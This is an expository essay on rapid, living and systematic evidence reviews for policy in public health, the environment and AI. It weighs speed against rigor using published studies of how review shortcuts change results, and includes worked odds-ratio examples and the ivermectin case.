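# Fast-turnaround research for AI policy: what advice in public health and environmental policy shows about speed and rigor

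## Speed, rigor and influence in policy advice

Fast-turnaround policy research gives officials findings by the time they have to make a decision. It usually takes days, weeks or a few months to answer questions that researchers would otherwise spend a year or more on. Public health and environmental policy have long used such research, and researchers in both fields have standing arrangements for producing it, such as shortened literature reviews and teams that investigate outbreaks while they are still spreading. Governments now want the same kind of research on artificial intelligence (AI), where products change within months.

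Researchers rarely set the deadline for policy advice. A legislature may have scheduled a vote, a health ministry may have to decide this week whether to close schools during a growing outbreak, or a regulator may need to attach conditions to a release before the date a company has announced. Findings that arrive a week late cannot change the decision, though they may help with the next one of that kind. Breckon, Oliver and colleagues (2023) warn in *Rapid Evidence Assessments*, a guide for British officials who commission research, that sign-off, peer review and proof-reading can delay finished work so long that the commissioner misses "a key window of influence".

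Lateness is a common complaint in studies of how officials use evidence. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covers 145 such studies. Of these, 63 named the availability of research as a factor and 49 named collaboration between researchers and policymakers, according to *Reducing the global burden of Preterm Birth through knowledge transfer and exchange*. *Designing a rapid response program to support evidence-informed decision-making* lists the lack of timely, relevant research among the most frequently reported barriers. How often people mention a factor does not establish how much it matters.

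When research doesn't arrive in time, officials decide anyway, relying on whichever expert is available, one well-known study, or a literature review that doesn't state how its studies were chosen. Breckon and colleagues give deworming as an example. In 2004 the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer reported that deworming tablets improved children's health and school outcomes, and many governments and donors then promoted mass treatment. The Campbell Collaboration, which reviews evidence on social policy, later combined 52 studies and found little or no average effect on school attendance, achievement or mortality, but its review came out in 2017, thirteen years after the first study and later than any government could have waited.

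### How a systematic review works

People usually judge quick advice against the systematic review, a study that finds, appraises and combines all the research on one question by a method fixed in advance. Cochrane, an international organization that publishes reviews of health treatments, pioneered the method. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* reports that Cochrane's database held 7,122 reviews in July 2018. The environmental counterpart is far smaller. In *Predicting the time needed for environmental systematic reviews and systematic maps*, Haddaway and Westgate (2018) found 66 systematic reviews from the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence between May 2012 and March 2017. An environment official is therefore much less likely than a health official to find a finished review.

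A review starts with a question, which reviewers of treatments usually state in four parts, abbreviated PICO: the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. The vague question "do antibiotics help with bronchitis?" becomes "in adults with acute bronchitis, do antibiotics shorten the cough, compared with a placebo?"

Next the team writes a protocol that sets out which studies will count, where to search and how to combine results. Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024), in *Starting a review*, the first chapter of Cochrane's handbook, explain that the protocol comes first because reviewers who already know what the studies found may unintentionally choose criteria that favor one answer. A published protocol also lets outsiders criticize the method while the team can still change it. Cochrane recommends that teams enter it in PROSPERO, a public register of reviews, and expects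 them to report any later departure from it.

The search then covers several databases and, where possible, unpublished work, without limits on language. Whether a study is published can depend on its result, so a search of published papers alone may find too many favourable results. Reviewers next read titles and abstracts, discard most of the studies, and read the rest in full. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires at least two people to decide independently whether each study qualifies, though a second person is only desirable for the first pass over abstracts. *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* (Borah, Brown and colleagues, 2017) examined 195 reviews, whose searches returned between 27 and 92,020 records. On average, reviewers kept under 3% of the records.

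The team records the design, participants and results of each remaining study (data extraction), ideally again with two people working separately. It then assesses each study's risk of bias, for instance by checking how the researchers assigned participants to groups and whether participants knew which group they were in.

The reviewers then combine the results, and where the studies measure the same thing, they can do this with a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average. In the common inverse-variance method, each study's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error, so a precise study with a standard error of 0.1 gets a weight of 100 and an imprecise one with a standard error of 0.5 gets a weight of 4. A team working quickly may therefore get a different answer if it misses the precise study, but missing the imprecise one will hardly change the average. Finally, the reviewers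 rate how certain the combined evidence is, and the manuscript goes to peer review.

Systematic reviews in Borah and colleagues' sample took a mean of 67.3 weeks of elapsed time from registered start to publication, with a range of 6 to 186 weeks and about five authors per review. In an earlier study that they cite, specialists at a private company spent a median of 1,110 hours on a review, or roughly 28 full-time weeks for one person. The samples differ, so the comparison is loose, but a good part of the 67 weeks is probably waiting, because academics fit reviews around other duties and journals then take time to publish them. Bugajska, Hild and colleagues (2025), in *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review*, found a median of about 120 days between submission and publication alone. The animal-research reviews they studied took a median of 11.5 months to complete,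 compared with the 6.8 months their authors had forecast, and about half of the registered protocols never led to a published review. Jonathan Breckon, in a 2022 post on a London School of Economics blog, puts the cost of a systematic review at around £100,000.

### The parts of rigor

A quick study can be rigorous in one respect but not in another, so checking each part of rigor separately is more useful than asking whether the study is rigorous overall.

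Completeness is the share of relevant studies that the team found, and it depends on where the team searched and who screened the results. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* summarizes a trial by Gartlehner and colleagues in which one person screening abstracts missed 13% of relevant studies and two people missed 3%. Limiting a search by date can also miss relevant studies. Breckon mentions a 2021 rapid review on water fluoridation for the UK Parliament that had to draw on a core study from the 1970s, which a search limited to recent years would have missed.

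A team can find every study and still copy the numbers down wrongly. In the trial reported in *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis*, errors affected about 60 to 65% of the studies at first and still affected 40 to 45% after a second check. Many such errors are harmless. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes a comparison in which two independent extractors made fewer errors than one extractor with a checker and took 49 minutes longer on average, but the pooled results barely differed. That comparison covered only six meta-analyses.

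Openness about method means an outsider could retrace the work. The protocol is public, and the report gives the number of records at each stage and lists the studies the team rejected late on, with reasons. Stated uncertainty means the advice comes with a judgment of how far to trust it. Cochrane requires review teams to plan in their protocol how they will make that judgment using GRADE, a standard scheme.

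Advice is independent when its authors and funders have no stake in the answer. Cochrane bars companies with an interest in a review's findings from funding it, and bars their employees from writing it (Cumpston and Flemyng, 2024, *Planning a Cochrane Review*). In policy work, the ministry that pays for the advice may itself want a particular answer, which this rule does not address.

The last part is correction after publication. Cochrane authors are responsible for answering comments and updating their reviews as needed. Cochrane once aimed to update every review every two years, but now gives priority to those that matter most clinically.

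Searching widely and doing each task twice can take months, but posting a protocol, declaring interests and saying how sure one is of the findings take hours or days. A deadline can therefore excuse an incomplete search, but it is a poor excuse for not disclosing the method.

### Four ways to gain time

A team can save time by dropping steps, putting more people on the work at once, automating, or preparing before the question comes. Breckon and colleagues give nearly the same list, but their fourth strategy is relying on existing systematic reviews, which is one form of preparation.

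Dropping steps is the most common way to speed up a review. Teams often use one reviewer instead of two, skip the appraisal of bias, or leave out reports that never appeared in journals. A rapid review, which keeps the logic of a systematic review but shortens or omits some stages, typically takes three to six months. It is less complete and more prone to error than a full systematic review. Breckon recalls an older warning from reviewers at the EPPI Centre, a London group that specializes in such work, that a shortened review may end up neither rigorous nor on time.

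A larger team can keep every step of a review and do several at once, with some reviewers appraising the first studies while others are still screening. This costs money and wears staff out, and interviewees told Breckon and colleagues that teams could not sustain it. Bugajska and colleagues also found no significant difference in completion time between teams of more than four authors and smaller ones. Undivided attention may matter more than team size. Breckon describes a program in the north of England that kept doctoral students and junior researchers in a hotel for a week to write rapid reviews, at about £2,336 each.

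By 2023, automation was routine for removing duplicate records and helping to sift abstracts. Breckon and colleagues judged it not yet accurate enough for extracting data or synthesizing findings, but they wrote before today's language models. The Systematic Review Accelerator, an Australian project under Paul Glasziou, aimed to finish a systematic review in two weeks without skipping any steps.

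Teams can do the slow work before a request arrives by writing and reviewing a protocol, agreeing contracts, or keeping a collection of studies they have already sorted. *Study-based registers reduce waste in systematic reviewing* makes the case for such collections. Existing reviews also help. The McMaster Health Forum in Canada once answered a question about home care in three days, partly because 36 systematic reviews on the subject already existed. Of the four ways, preparation sacrifices the least rigor once a request arrives, but somebody has to guess the question beforehand, and prepared material goes out of date.

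### Reliability and influence

Reliability is how often a fast answer agrees with a later, fuller or better one. Researchers can measure it by counting the studies that a shortcut misses, or by applying the shortcut to finished reviews and recalculating the results, as *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* does with 2,512 Cochrane reviews. They can also ask whether the written conclusion would change, which is closest to what an official cares about. These measures can give different results. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites one study in which single screening altered no conclusions and another in which it substantially altered three of six.

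Fuller reviews are an imperfect standard for judging quick ones. They contain errors too, and a later answer may differ only because new studies have come out since. A disagreement therefore doesn't prove that the quick team was careless.

Influence is harder to define, because officials use advice in three different ways, which specialists call instrumental, conceptual and symbolic. In instrumental use, advice changes a decision, as when a minister who had planned to close schools reads a review and keeps them open. In conceptual use, it changes how officials understand a problem without settling any particular choice, as when a ministry comes to treat an infection as airborne and bases its later rules on that. In symbolic use, officials cite advice to justify something they had already decided.

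Researchers study influence by interviewing officials, tracing citations in policy documents and, occasionally, asking decision-makers what they intend before and after they read a summary. Citations don't show whether research shaped a decision or was used to justify one already made, and officials have reasons to describe themselves as open to evidence. To measure influence, researchers need to know what officials would have decided without the advice, which is seldom recorded. *Designing a rapid response program to support evidence-informed decision-making* lists agreement with what decision-makers already believe or want among the most frequently reported aids to the use of research, which is a reason to be wary of high uptake figures. Whether officials find the advice credible, relevant and fairly produced also affects uptake.

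Neither quality guarantees the other. A mistaken briefing can change a law, and a sound one can arrive after the vote.

### The AI setting

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) puts the time before one family of AI models supersedes another at six to nine months. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The newest model in the median publication was 474 days old when the work appeared, long enough for about two successions. Of the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor's release.

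Faster peer review would not solve this, because for 80.6% of the journal articles that appeared after a successor's release, the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript. A systematic review adds further delay. The median time from search to publication was eight months in 2013, so even a review of typical studies published on the day of its search would describe models about two years old by the time it came out.

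Part of the lag comes from which models researchers choose to study. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that in medical research the lag grew from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in mid-2026, and that reviews named models about three and a half quarters older than ordinary studies did. But the gap between slow and fast study designs nearly disappeared among papers on model families still in development. Researchers using slower designs were behind mainly because they more often studied discontinued models.

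Gabashvili notes that a newer model does not make an older finding false, and some results will carry over. But readers often cannot tell which model a result concerns. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) estimate in *Frontier Lag* that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited state their conclusions about "AI" in general, and an official short of time may read only the abstract.

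## Rapid evidence reviews

Rapid reviews mostly serve the many policy deadlines that are too short for a systematic review but leave time for more than an expert's memo. For example, the European Union's Transparency Directive gives authorities 90 days to assess a new medicine before deciding on either its price or its reimbursement, and 180 days before deciding on both, according to *Discrete choice experiment to determine preferences of decision-makers in healthcare*.

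### Definition and close relatives

*Updated recommendations for the Cochrane rapid review methods guidance for rapid reviews* (Garritty, Hamel and colleagues, 2024) says that rapid reviewers should state clearly which systematic review methods they simplified or omitted. It also sets an upper limit of six months. A review that includes every step of a systematic review is still a systematic review, even if a team finishes it in eight weeks.

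In practice, people use the term more loosely than this definition. *Paper 2*, a guide to performing rapid reviews, notes that no definition is universally accepted, partly because the name covers products with different purposes, audiences and timelines. British officials usually call the same thing a rapid evidence assessment. Breckon and colleagues quote the government's social research service, which described it as a tool for surveying the research "as comprehensively as possible, within the constraints of a given timetable".

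Suppose an education ministry is considering air filters for classrooms. It could ask an expert for a literature summary, which would cover the studies the expert already knows or finds quickly. Even if the summary is excellent, nobody can check which studies the expert left out, or why. An evidence map would sort the research into a grid, perhaps with types of filter down one side and outcomes such as absences and test scores along the top. It would show where studies cluster and where there are none, but not whether filters work. A scoping review would cover similar ground in prose, describing what researchers have studied and how they measured it, usually without rating the quality of the studies. A rapid review would answer one narrow question, such as whether filters reduce absences in primary schools, and include a judgment of how certain the answer is.

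A ministry that doesn't yet know its question is better off with an evidence map than a rapid review. Breckon and colleagues warn that a vague question is very hard to correct once a short review is under way, and they advise commissioners to ask for a preliminary search before settling on the question.

A document's title does not reliably show which of these it is. Garritty and colleagues count a published review as systematic only if it states its rules for including studies, searches at least two databases, assesses risk of bias, and lists and synthesizes the included studies. An official can check any document labeled a rapid review for the same four features.

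### The shortcuts and the errors they invite

The Cochrane guidance contains 24 recommendations. Some, such as involving a librarian in the search, protect quality. The table covers the ones that save time.

| Step | Shortcut in the guidance | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Few interventions and comparisons, and at most seven outcomes | The review overlooks a better alternative or an uncommon harm |
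| Dates | Only studies after a cutoff, with reasons | An old but important study drops out |
| Language | English only, unless the topic calls for others | The review misses fields that publish in other languages, such as complementary medicine |
| Study design | Good existing reviews first, then randomized trials, then other designs if needed | The team has nothing to report on a new problem that nobody has yet tested in a trial |
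| Databases | A small number, but at least two | Studies that only another database holds go missing |
| Unpublished work | Trial registries and reference lists only, or no search | Published, favorable results dominate |
| Screening | Two people screen about 20% of the records, then one continues alone | The single screener discards relevant studies |
| Data extraction | One person extracts, and a second checks the critical numbers | Copying errors survive in the numbers that nobody checks |
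| Existing reviews | The team copies data from them instead of from the original studies | The new review inherits their mistakes |
| Risk of bias | One person rates the main outcomes, and a second checks | A weak study passes as a strong one |
| Certainty | Ratings for the main comparison and critical outcomes only | Readers can't tell firm findings from weak ones elsewhere in the review |

Garritty and colleagues also advise against two other common shortcuts: leaving out the risk-of-bias assessment, which readers need to interpret the results, and having only one person screen every record in a Cochrane rapid review. Single screening cuts screening time by roughly 60%, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, but it can miss relevant studies. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization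 tools* cites an earlier analysis in which single screeners missed a median of 5% of the relevant studies, with a range from 0 to 58% across reviews.

The compromise is for two people to independently screen about a fifth of the records and, if their agreement is good, for one person to screen the rest. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, and the suggested threshold is 0.8. Garritty and colleagues say that the 20% comes from their experience and not from research. It may be too low for small searches. In a search that returns 1,000 records, a fifth is 200. Reviewers on average keep under 3% of what they find, so those 200 records will contain about six relevant studies, and agreement on six studies is little evidence that one person can reliably screen the other 800 records.

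Much of the guidance, including everything on bias, synthesis and certainty, is likewise explicitly based on expert opinion. Research evidence supports only the recommendations on involving the people who will use the review, choosing databases, checking the search strategy, piloting data extraction, and limiting dates and language. Garritty and colleagues fairly point out that the evidence for many established steps in full systematic reviews is also limited or outdated.

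Teams don't always follow the guidance. An evaluation of the 2020 interim version looked at 128 rapid reviews, 17 from Cochrane and 111 from elsewhere, and included 20 interviews. Many teams skipped the peer review of their search strategy, which is worrying because unchecked searches often miss many studies. Some teams did more double screening than the guidance required. Interviewees found the guidance hard to apply without experience of systematic reviews, and the 2024 version recommends that only experienced reviewers lead rapid reviews.

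The last recommendation, which takes almost no extra work, is that teams describe each shortcut and discuss how it might have affected the findings. *Rapid review method series* (Stevens, Hersi and colleagues, 2024) has since provided interim guidance on what a rapid review should report.

### Odds ratios and a missed trial

Most tests of these shortcuts measure how much they change an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't. If 10 of 100 treated patients die, the odds of death are 10/90, or 0.11. If 20 of 100 untreated patients die, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is 0.11 divided by 0.25, or 0.44. A ratio of 1 means the treatment made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means lower odds of death among treated patients.

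A meta-analysis of odds ratios can use the inverse-variance weights described earlier, but on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the square of a trial's standard error is the sum of one divided by each of its four counts. For the trial above, that is 1/10 + 1/90 + 1/20 + 1/80, or 0.174, so its weight is 1/0.174, or about 5.8. The combined odds ratio has a 95% confidence interval, a range that reflects how much chance could have moved the estimate. Researchers call the result statistically significant if the interval excludes 1.

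Here are three invented trials of one treatment, the first of which is the trial just described.

| Trial | Deaths among treated | Deaths among untreated | Odds ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.44 | 5.8 |
| B | 12 of 150 | 20 of 150 | 0.57 | 6.7 |
| C | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 1.00 | 45.0 |

A review that finds all three trials gets a pooled odds ratio of 0.86, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.12, so the treatment has no clear effect. If a rapid review misses trial C because it never appeared in a journal, the pooled ratio is 0.51, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.88, and the treatment seems to halve the odds of death. If the review missed trial B instead, the ratio would be 0.91 and the conclusion would match that of the full review.

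*Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches led to identical or very similar effect* (Ewald, Klerings and colleagues, 2020) describes a Cochrane review that pooled five trials to find out how many patients stopped a treatment because of adverse events. Two of the trials, which carried 82.5% of the weight, were unpublished data from the industry sponsor. None of the shortened searches tested found either trial, and the odds ratio changed by as much as 2.39-fold. Harms like these are the kind of result most likely to be hard to find in journals.

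### How often a shortcut changes the answer

The largest test is a simulation by Iain Marshall and colleagues in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*. They took 2,512 Cochrane reviews that had pooled results for a yes-or-no outcome, covering 16,088 studies. For each shortcut, they removed the studies it would have missed and recalculated the result. The table shows their main findings as shares of the 2,512 meta-analyses.

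| Shortcut | No usable data left | Statistical significance changed | Odds ratio moved by 20% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed only | 3.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% |
| Last 20 years only | 10.8% | 3.9% | 9.7% |
| Last 10 years only | 29.8% | 7.8% | 17.9% |
| Last 5 years only | 49.4% | 9.2% | 19.3% |
| No trials under 50 people | 9.8% | 3.4% | 9.6% |
| No trials under 200 people | 45.1% | 6.2% | 13.6% |
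| Largest trial only | 1.8% | 16.8% | 42.9% |

The abstract reports that statistical significance changed in 6.5 to 38.6% of meta-analyses. Those figures count a meta-analysis that lost all its data as a change, and the detailed results include a higher figure, 58.6% for the five-year limit. Searching only PubMed, the free database of medical papers, changed results the least. The often-quoted 10% risk that this shortcut moves the odds ratio by more than 20% also includes the 3.9% of meta-analyses that lost all their data.

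A team that finds no trials knows this and can search more widely or tell officials that it has no answer, but a team doesn't know when missing trials have changed its result. Such changes were less common than the headline range might lead readers to expect. Searching PubMed alone changed the statistical significance of only 66 of the 2,512 results. In 52 of those, a significant effect stopped being significant, as one would expect with less data, and in the other 14 a nonsignificant effect became significant.

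The results are fragile because the reviews are small. The median meta-analysis in the sample had four studies, and the median study had 101 participants, so losing one or two studies can easily change the result. The small size of the reviews is also why the date limits did so much harm.

Marshall and colleagues found no sign that the shortcuts consistently made treatments look better or worse. They also found that the missing studies were generally worse. Of the studies outside PubMed, 65% had a high or unclear risk of bias from the way researchers assigned patients to groups, compared with 49% of those in it. The shortened result may therefore sometimes be more accurate than the full one. An older analysis they cite, by Egger and colleagues, concluded that a team with limited time might do better to assess bias carefully in the studies it finds easily than to search for all of them. This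 advice is reasonable on average, but in Ewald's example most of the evidence came from the hard-to-find trials.

The simulation probably overstates how well PubMed performs, because Marshall and colleagues assumed that a search would find every study in the database, and real searches miss some. They cite a reanalysis of 120 reviews, which found that MEDLINE, the main part of PubMed, contained 92.3% of the relevant articles, but the reviewers' own search strategies retrieved only 72.6%.

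It is also unclear how much time the shortcut saves. Librarians in one survey needed about five hours on average to adapt a search to another database, a small part of a review that takes months, but a second database also adds abstracts to screen. Marshall and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether shortcuts are what make rapid reviews faster. Commissioned reviews tend to have narrower questions, experienced staff and someone monitoring the deadline, and these may matter more.

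Ewald and colleagues reran the searches for 47 Cochrane meta-analyses, covering 444 trials and about 360,000 participants, instead of assuming that the searches were perfect. They repeated each search in 14 shortened forms, for a total of 658 searches. The shortened forms used MEDLINE, Embase (another large medical database) and CENTRAL (Cochrane's register of trials), alone or combined, with or without checking reference lists. Depending on the form, the pooled estimate was identical to the original in 34 to 79% of the meta-analyses. In 6 to 13%, it pointed in the opposite direction or could no longer be calculated.

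Those opposite results were less serious than they sound, because none was statistically significant and most were estimates near 1 that had crossed to the other side of it. Half of the estimates didn't change at all, and three quarters changed by no more than 1.07-fold. Searching at least two sources found many more studies than searching one, but Ewald and colleagues could not identify a combination of sources that was clearly better than the others.

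In *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2018) looked instead at whether shortened searches changed reviews' written conclusions. They tested 840 shortened searches, including Ewald's 658, across 60 Cochrane reviews. When a search missed studies, they recalculated the results and asked the original review authors whether their conclusion would be different. According to the study's protocol, *Assessing the validity of abbreviated literature searches for rapid reviews*, the team updated the numbers for the review authors but not the grading of the evidence.

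Shortening a review's literature search is much more likely to leave officials less sure of the right conclusion than to give them the wrong one. Counting lower certainty as a change, conclusions changed in 8% of reviews with the most thorough of the shortened searches and in 27% with a search of Embase alone. Searches that combined two databases, or one database with reference lists, led to the opposite conclusion in about 2% of reviews.

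These studies test one shortcut at a time, but a real rapid review can take several at once. Marshall and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison of 16 real rapid reviews with systematic reviews on the same topics. The conclusions were similar, with two exceptions. In one, the systematic review lacked a key study. In the other, two rapid reviews did not highlight a link with early death that the systematic review had identified. Sixteen pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, and the rapid reviews described their methods so poorly that it was hard to tell which shortcuts they had taken.

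*Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* describes a harsher test, in which reviewers used both a short search and a single screener. They wrote three rapid reviews on each of three topics that Cochrane had already covered, and seven of the nine reached the Cochrane conclusion. All six reviews on the two cancer topics did so, though with less certainty on one topic. On the third topic, whether unconditional cash payments reduce poverty, one review reached the same conclusion and the other two had too little information to reach any.

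The short search found 9 of 10 relevant studies on prostate cancer but only 7 of 21 on cash payments, because the other 14 were in reports outside the journals or in journals that PubMed doesn't index. Error rates from drug trials are therefore probably too low for social policy. The same is probably true of AI policy, where much of the evidence appears in preprints and company reports.

### How much error officials will accept

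Wagner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2017), in *Trading certainty for speed*, asked people who use reviews how much risk of error they would accept to get an answer sooner. They analyzed answers from 325 people, mostly guideline developers and health officials, in 2016. Each respondent considered up to three decisions: whether to pay for an expensive new drug for a chronic infection, whether to recommend a vaccine against a cancer-causing virus, and whether to prefer newer heart drugs over older ones. The survey assumed that a systematic review would take 18 months and be certainly right, while a rapid review would take three months and might be wrong. Respondents marked the highest risk of a wrong answer they would accept, from 0 to 50%.

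People would accept a median added risk of 10% that a review's conclusion was wrong. The median was also 10% for the new drug and the vaccine, but 6.5% for the heart drugs, where doctors already had a treatment and may have been able to wait. Answers covered the whole scale, from people who would accept no added risk to people who would still find a review useful if it were as likely to be wrong as right.

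The survey was limited because the choices were hypothetical, the researchers recruited through professional networks and referrals, and real systematic reviews can be wrong. Still, 10% has become the usual benchmark. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues used the same margin in their test and required the whole confidence interval to fall below it. The rate of opposite conclusions met this requirement, at 2% (interval 0 to 9%). The rate of conclusions with reduced certainty did not, even for the fullest of the shortened searches, at 8% (interval 3 to 18%).

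Marshall and colleagues found that every shortcut exceeded the 10% figure when they counted changes of 5% in the odds ratio. That comparison is too strict, as they partly concede, because a shift in one odds ratio is not a wrong answer. They advise accepting a PubMed-only search when time or money is short, but insisting on a fuller review for national guidelines and drug licensing. Beyond the statistical risk, they note that courts can review how guideline bodies reach their decisions, and that leaving out relevant research could damage public confidence even when it would not have changed the result.

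### Ivermectin and the limits of any review

All these comparisons treat the longer review as the correct one. Reviews of ivermectin during the COVID-19 pandemic went wrong for a reason largely unrelated to how many databases the teams searched. *Misleading Meta-Analyses during COVID-19 Pandemic* recounts how a laboratory experiment prompted a debate about whether this antiparasitic drug could treat the disease. Elgazzar and colleagues then posted a preprint, a paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, on a trial in Egypt. It was one of the largest randomized trials of the drug at the time, and it reported that ivermectin cut deaths by more than 90%.

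Many reviews pooled the ivermectin trial's results. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* reports that the trial supplied the largest group of hospital patients in a review by Kory and colleagues and affected all of that review's meta-analyses. Outsiders later obtained the raw data. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Ivermectin*, some patients seemed to have died before the trial started, and others appeared in repeated groups of four, as if copied and pasted. Research Square, which hosted the trial's preprint, withdrew it on 14 July 2021, citing evidence of plagiarism and anomalies in the data.

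In *Correction*, a notice about another of these reviews, Cruciani acknowledged that the team had submitted its manuscript in August 2021 without knowing that the trial had been withdrawn. The team had followed the standard methods, using a risk-of-bias checklist and GRADE, and had rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. Such checklists rely on the trial's own description of how patients were randomized and results measured, so they can catch a badly designed trial but can miss an invented one whose report describes a sound design.

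Reviews that rated their studies for risk of bias still disagreed about ivermectin. *Ivermectin under scrutiny* lists several of them. Padhy and colleagues, and later Kow and colleagues, reported fewer deaths with the drug, while Roman and colleagues found no reduction among patients who mostly had mild disease. An official could have found a published meta-analysis to support either recommending ivermectin or not recommending it. Padhy's team rated every study it used as having a high risk of bias, Kow's rated four of six that way, and Roman's rated eight of ten.

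*Exploring some questions about meta-analysis* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, discusses an analysis from the website ivmmeta.com that pooled 29 ivermectin studies. The analysis estimated a risk ratio of 0.33, a two-thirds reduction in risk, with a narrow interval. But the interval accounts only for chance, and if many of the studies share large biases, averaging them produces a precise but wrong estimate. The post recommends discarding such studies before doing anything else.

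A slower team might have avoided the Egyptian trial, but only because somebody else had exposed it in the meantime. Waiting is not a dependable safeguard, because retractions can take years, as BMJ Group's *Beyond retractions* notes. It also summarizes work by Xu and colleagues, who examined 3,902 meta-analyses containing trials that journals later retracted. Removing those trials changed the statistical significance of 16% of the results and reversed the direction of 8.4%, and 157 clinical guidelines had cited the affected reviews. However, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, in *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, cite an earlier analysis of 50 meta-analyses in which retractions had little influence, though the researchers who did it expected the effect to vary with the context.

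Researchers have since proposed several ways to check whether trials are genuine. BMJ Group argues for looking beyond formal retractions, which it regards as a small part of the problem. Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues (2022) did this in *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*. They rated each prevention trial with Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool, checked the raw data where they could get it, and grouped the trials by quality. Of the four trials, they rated one as potentially fraudulent, two as having a high risk of bias and one as raising some concerns. Reviewers depend on the researchers who ran a trial to share its raw data, which may take longer than a rapid review allows.

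Other checks are quick enough for a rapid review. CRESS, a French epidemiology research center, points reviewers to the Feet of Clay Detector, a free tool for checking whether a paper relies on retracted work. A team can also recalculate its result without the most influential trial, as in the invented example above, and tell the official if the conclusion depends on that trial. The team needs to report this recalculation as openly as the original review. When Kory and colleagues reran their analysis without the Egyptian trial, they reported that the results were largely unaffected, but they had also added three studies and removed another without declaring these changes.

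Systematic reviews from the same period also often duplicated one another. *Duplication and nonregistration of COVID‐19 systematic reviews* (Helliwell, Thompson and colleagues, 2022) identified 31 systematic reviews of COVID-19 treatments and other interventions from the first half of 2020. Only four had a publicly registered protocol, and 15 were involved in duplication. *Assessment of Duplicate Evidence in Systematic Reviews of Imaging Findings of Children* describes an extreme case. Within six months, researchers had published more systematic reviews of what scans show in children with COVID-19 than there were original studies, and no review included all of those studies.

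Some repetition is useful because a second team may catch the first one's mistakes. Puljak and Lund (2023), in *Definition, harms, and prevention of redundant systematic reviews*, note that there is no agreed definition of a redundant review or limit on acceptable overlap. The COVID-19 duplicates mostly wasted effort. Ten overlapping reviews take ten teams away from unanswered questions, and an official must then work out why the reviews differ.

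Registration should help prevent duplication, because a team can look up who is already working on a question before it starts, but this works only if people look. *Extent and nature of duplication in PROSPERO using COVID-19-related registrations* (Beresford, Walker and Stewart, 2022) found duplicate questions on the register during the surge of pandemic reviews. Somebody commissioning a rapid review can check the register in an hour or so, and may find a team that is already halfway through. It may be worth asking that team to keep its review up to date instead of paying for another.

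### Environmental policy

Environment ministries commission rapid reviews too. Breckon and colleagues' examples from British government include a 2019 set of reviews for the environment ministry on microplastics in rivers and estuaries, and a 2021 assessment for the foreign ministry of how climate change affects migration. Their advice to commissioners covers all social and environmental fields and differs little from Cochrane's. They recommend using at least two reviewers, doing some appraisal of quality, and reporting every shortcut openly. They also suggest pausing after the search and again after screening, when the team knows how much work is left, to decide what it can finish by the deadline.

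They endorse four principles that the Royal Society and the Academy of Medical Sciences drew up for evidence synthesis, which should be inclusive, rigorous, transparent and accessible. "Inclusive" here means that policymakers take part throughout and that the review considers many types of evidence. That suits environmental questions, such as how microplastics affect a river or how drought affects migration, which often have no randomized trials to draw on. Garritty and colleagues say they have not adapted their guidance to questions other than whether a health intervention works, so an environmental team can use its general principles but can't rely on its details.

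The accuracy figures carry over even less well. Marshall, Ewald, Nussbaumer-Streit and their colleagues all tested shortcuts against Cochrane reviews of health care, so the error rates they found are not evidence about environmental reviews. A similar environmental test would have a much smaller sample, because the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence has published far fewer reviews than Cochrane.

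The closest guide is the review of cash payments, where short searches found a third of the relevant studies. Environmental research is similar in some ways, since government agencies and conservation groups publish many of their findings in reports that medical databases don't cover. A ministry that wants a rapid review on such a topic should probably use its extra days to search those sources, even if that means leaving out a second journal database.

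## Living reviews and AI-assisted reviews

Rapid reviews are quick because the reviewers do less. A team can also answer an official's question quickly without dropping any steps of a systematic review, by keeping a finished review up to date or by using software for some of the steps.

### Keeping a review current

An ordinary systematic review includes only evidence found by its last search, and within two years about 23% of them lack new evidence that could change their conclusions. Julian Elliott, an Australian doctor and researcher, and colleagues proposed living systematic reviews as a remedy in 2014. In 2017 they defined a living systematic review as one that reviewers continually update, adding relevant new evidence as it becomes available. They recommended it for questions that matter to current decisions, where the evidence is uncertain and new studies are likely. A living review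 of whether smoking causes lung cancer would waste money, because no new study is going to change the answer.

In a living review, the team first completes a full review. Its protocol says how often the team will search again and what will trigger a new analysis. The team might rerun its saved search each month and screen the new records, perhaps a few dozen instead of several thousand. If none qualifies, the team publishes only the new search date, so officials can see that the answer still holds.

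When a new study qualifies, the team can add it immediately or wait until enough new evidence has accumulated to matter. Adding every study promptly keeps the review complete, but each addition means extracting data, rating bias and recalculating the result. The team can save some of this work by using a study's weight to decide when to add it. Suppose a living review contained only trials A and B from the invented example in the previous section, which have a combined weight of 12.5. Trial C, with a weight of 45, would dominate the result, so the team should add it immediately. A trial with a weight of 0.5 could wait for the next scheduled update.

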